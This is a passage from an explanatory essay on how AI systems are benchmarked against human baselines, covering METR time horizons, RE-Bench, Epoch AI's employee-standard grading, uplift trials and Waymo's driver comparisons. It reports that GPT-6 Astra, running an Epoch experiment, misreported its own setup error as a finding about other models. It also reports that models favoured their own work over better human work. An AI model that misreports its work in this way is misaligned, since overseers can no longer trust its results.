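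Small errors compound here, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, and a colleague's review makes a large difference. Suppose an accountant gets each of ten linked numbers right 90% of the time. The whole table will be correct only 35% of the time, but a colleague who catches half the errors raises that to 60%. Mercor's accountants had no colleague to check their work or answer questions, and no earlier experience with the company whose books they were closing.

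Attention to detail is part of the target ability, because a wrong number in the accounts is a fault whatever caused it. So the study is good evidence that Claude can do this piece of work better than one accountant alone. An accounting firm that wants to replace staff would need to know the error rate of its normal process, including the review, and consider the duties that Mercor left out, such as talking to clients and working out what to ask them.

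Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but dropped the idea because the model's perfect score left no room for improvement. Accountants using AI could not have beaten that score, but testing them could still have been informative. In Goh's study, doctors using GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone, and accountants might likewise have overruled correct answers. Mercor could also have timed how long accountants took to check the model's table, and included some wrong tables to see whether they noticed. A firm that needs a licensed person to sign the accounts will want those results more than the score of either the model or the accountants alone.

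### How METR measures work in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses professionals to measure how difficult a task is. It pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a task as fast as they can, then checks how often a model succeeds at tasks of that length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. If a task takes people *t* hours, the chance of success is roughly

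P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *h* is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task and not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

People generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, so this baseline avoids most of the faults in the medical and accounting studies. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people have about five years' relevant experience on average but little or no knowledge of the particular project, which is the baseline's main weakness. METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors.

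A contractor fixing a fault in an unfamiliar program must first learn how the program is organised, which parts depend on one another and how to test a change. The program's maintainer already knows this and may recognise the fault from its description. In the 2025 research, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve a small set of issues in METR's own code.

Suppose a fix takes a contractor ten hours and the maintainer one. A model that can make the fix saves a day's work for a company that would have hired the contractor, but it saves the maintainer one hour, minus the time spent checking the fix. The ten-hour figure is correct for the contractor, but many readers take it to mean ten hours of an experienced employee's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge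 workers, but contractors' times alone can't support that conclusion.

### Two hours, eight hours or 32

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) shows how much the time allowed can affect a comparison. It has seven open-ended problems in AI research, such as making a program run faster. 61 experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as much as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, split across separate attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as much as the agents.

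All three results come from the same experiment, so someone could have reported only one of them and concluded either that AI was four times as good as the experts or that it was half as good. The experts probably spent much of their first two hours reading unfamiliar code, while the agents could start testing solutions almost at once and then ran out of good ideas. The short limit therefore mostly measured how quickly each side got started. The longer time budgets were a better guide to performance on research projects that last weeks.

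The agents in that study are now two years old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Checking how the performance of models and people changes with more time may still be worthwhile, because a model that leads after eight hours may not lead after a month.

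### The present horizon and its uncertain human side

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In March 2025, the longest tasks models could finish took a person about an hour. Faisal bases the report on METR's latest update, which added longer tasks, and writes that this length, called the time horizon, keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

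The data on human performance have become weaker as the tasks have become longer. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. To replace them with measurements, METR would have to pay several skilled people to spend a working week or more on each of the longest tasks, and some of those people would fail.

Failed attempts distort even the older data, because METR averages only the successful ones. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR counts the task as two hours long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons could also be too high. METR (2026) noted in March that uncertainty about task lengths tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models, and that correcting for it might lower them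 by 30%, though the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

The trend in models' time horizons is more reliable than their absolute level. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how he treated the human times, because an error that affects all tasks alike moves every model's horizon by the same factor. But he could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the trend too.

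A given increase in human time also does not mean the same increase in difficulty for AI systems everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

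These figures describe work that a computer can mark. METR also asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers might use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were enough of these tasks to show a weakness, but too few to measure how quickly it is shrinking. According to Faisal, the best design was already "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

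Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection, based on data about how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. He estimates that the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly nine hours and six hours for the same models, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

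Part of this gap may come from the human baseline. If the companies counted the time their own staff would need, 16 minutes of that work could correspond to between one and five hours of a contractor's, going by METR's small comparison. That would explain much of the gap, and the rest could come from vaguer instructions, stricter judges, or requests that nobody could have fulfilled. Naam is right that an employer should not use METR's figure to predict how much of an employee's day a model can take over.

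### Grading against an employee's standard

The research group Epoch AI tried a baseline that suits an employer better. Its staff collected tasks they regularly do, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, and wrote down the criteria they would use to judge a colleague's work. A model that meets every criterion scores 100%, meaning Epoch would be willing to automate the task.

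In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they scored almost the same on Epoch's index of ordinary AI tests. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault when they have to check their own results.

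A model that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, because someone still has to find its mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer. The models produced nothing in 22% of the runs, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as a finding about their abilities. A supervisor would have to catch that mistake before using any of the work, which might take as long as running the experiment again.

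This baseline is demanding and partly imaginary, because employees also hand in drafts that their colleagues send back. If Epoch's staff had done the tasks in one attempt and a reviewer had marked their work blind, some would presumably have scored below 100% too. Buckner's warning about judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence applies here. The standard still makes sense for an employer deciding whether the work is good enough to use.

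No model passed any task, also partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing whatever models can do, models will fail every task that remains, however much work they have taken over. A count of the removed tasks would be a useful second result.

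The result also depended on which human the models were compared with. On one task, Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor but below the level Epoch expects of its employees. A company could reasonably use one of these models instead of hiring the contractor, but not yet in place of an expert on its staff.

METR and Epoch agree more than their headlines suggest, because METR's checkable tasks come with complete instructions, while Epoch's depend on taste, context and knowing what matters. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a related point about three other tests of office work. Their tasks are realistic but self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI can do a whole job.

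### What a new tool has to beat

A company that only wants to add an AI tool needs to know how the same workers perform with the tool and with what they use now. It doesn't need to know how the AI scores alone. METR made this kind of comparison in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 real tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

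The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The mistaken belief is still a reason to measure the effect instead of asking people about it. The result also fits the difference between contractors and maintainers, since a tool that explains code is less useful to someone who wrote that code.

By late 2026, few programmers work without AI, and the realistic alternative to a new model is usually an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study with an older model as the baseline. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

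That figure is relevant to deciding whether to upgrade. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helped compared with working without one, and a single task can't represent a research job. The pilot also doesn't show how much the people contributed. If Fable 5 could have done equally well without them, the company would need to decide whether to assign people to the task at all, not just which model to give them.

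### The attentive driver and the average one

The choice between an ideal human baseline and an actual one is clearest in driving. The robotaxi company Waymo has used both. Its NIEON model simulates a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", so never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. To give this driver human reaction times, Waymo's researchers used recordings of real drivers to estimate when an attentive person would realise that, for example, an oncoming car was about to turn across their path. The simulated driver starts to brake or swerve only after that, with a human-like delay.

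In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake with a simulated human driver. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The set of crashes was small, and the people who built the software also built the simulated driver.

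A baseline of actual crash rates includes drunk and distracted drivers. Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities. These results come from real traffic and include crashes that a driver causes as well as those a driver fails to avoid. However, many minor crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own, so researchers must estimate the missing human ones. This matters less for crashes with serious injuries, which rarely go unrecorded.

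The choice of baseline can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over the same distance ordinary drivers have 100 injury crashes, always-attentive drivers would have 60, and a driverless car has 70. A city that lets the car replace ordinary trips would prevent 30 crashes over that distance. But a company that advertised the car as safer than a careful driver would be making a false claim, and someone who always drives sober and alert would be slightly safer driving than riding in the driverless car.

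NIEON is useful for assessing the claim about careful drivers and for investigating whether a competent person could have avoided a particular crash. It is a poor guide to how many lives a fleet would save, because it assumes a driver who never looks away, and the drivers a fleet would replace sometimes do.

Even a comparison with actual drivers can be unfair if their cars differ from the AI system's. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, so the age of the cars explained little of the difference. For a taxi company, the alternative to a robotaxi is a professional driver in one of those newer cars. Researchers who worked with Waymo's rival Cruise came closer to that baseline in 2023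 by measuring crashes among human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.
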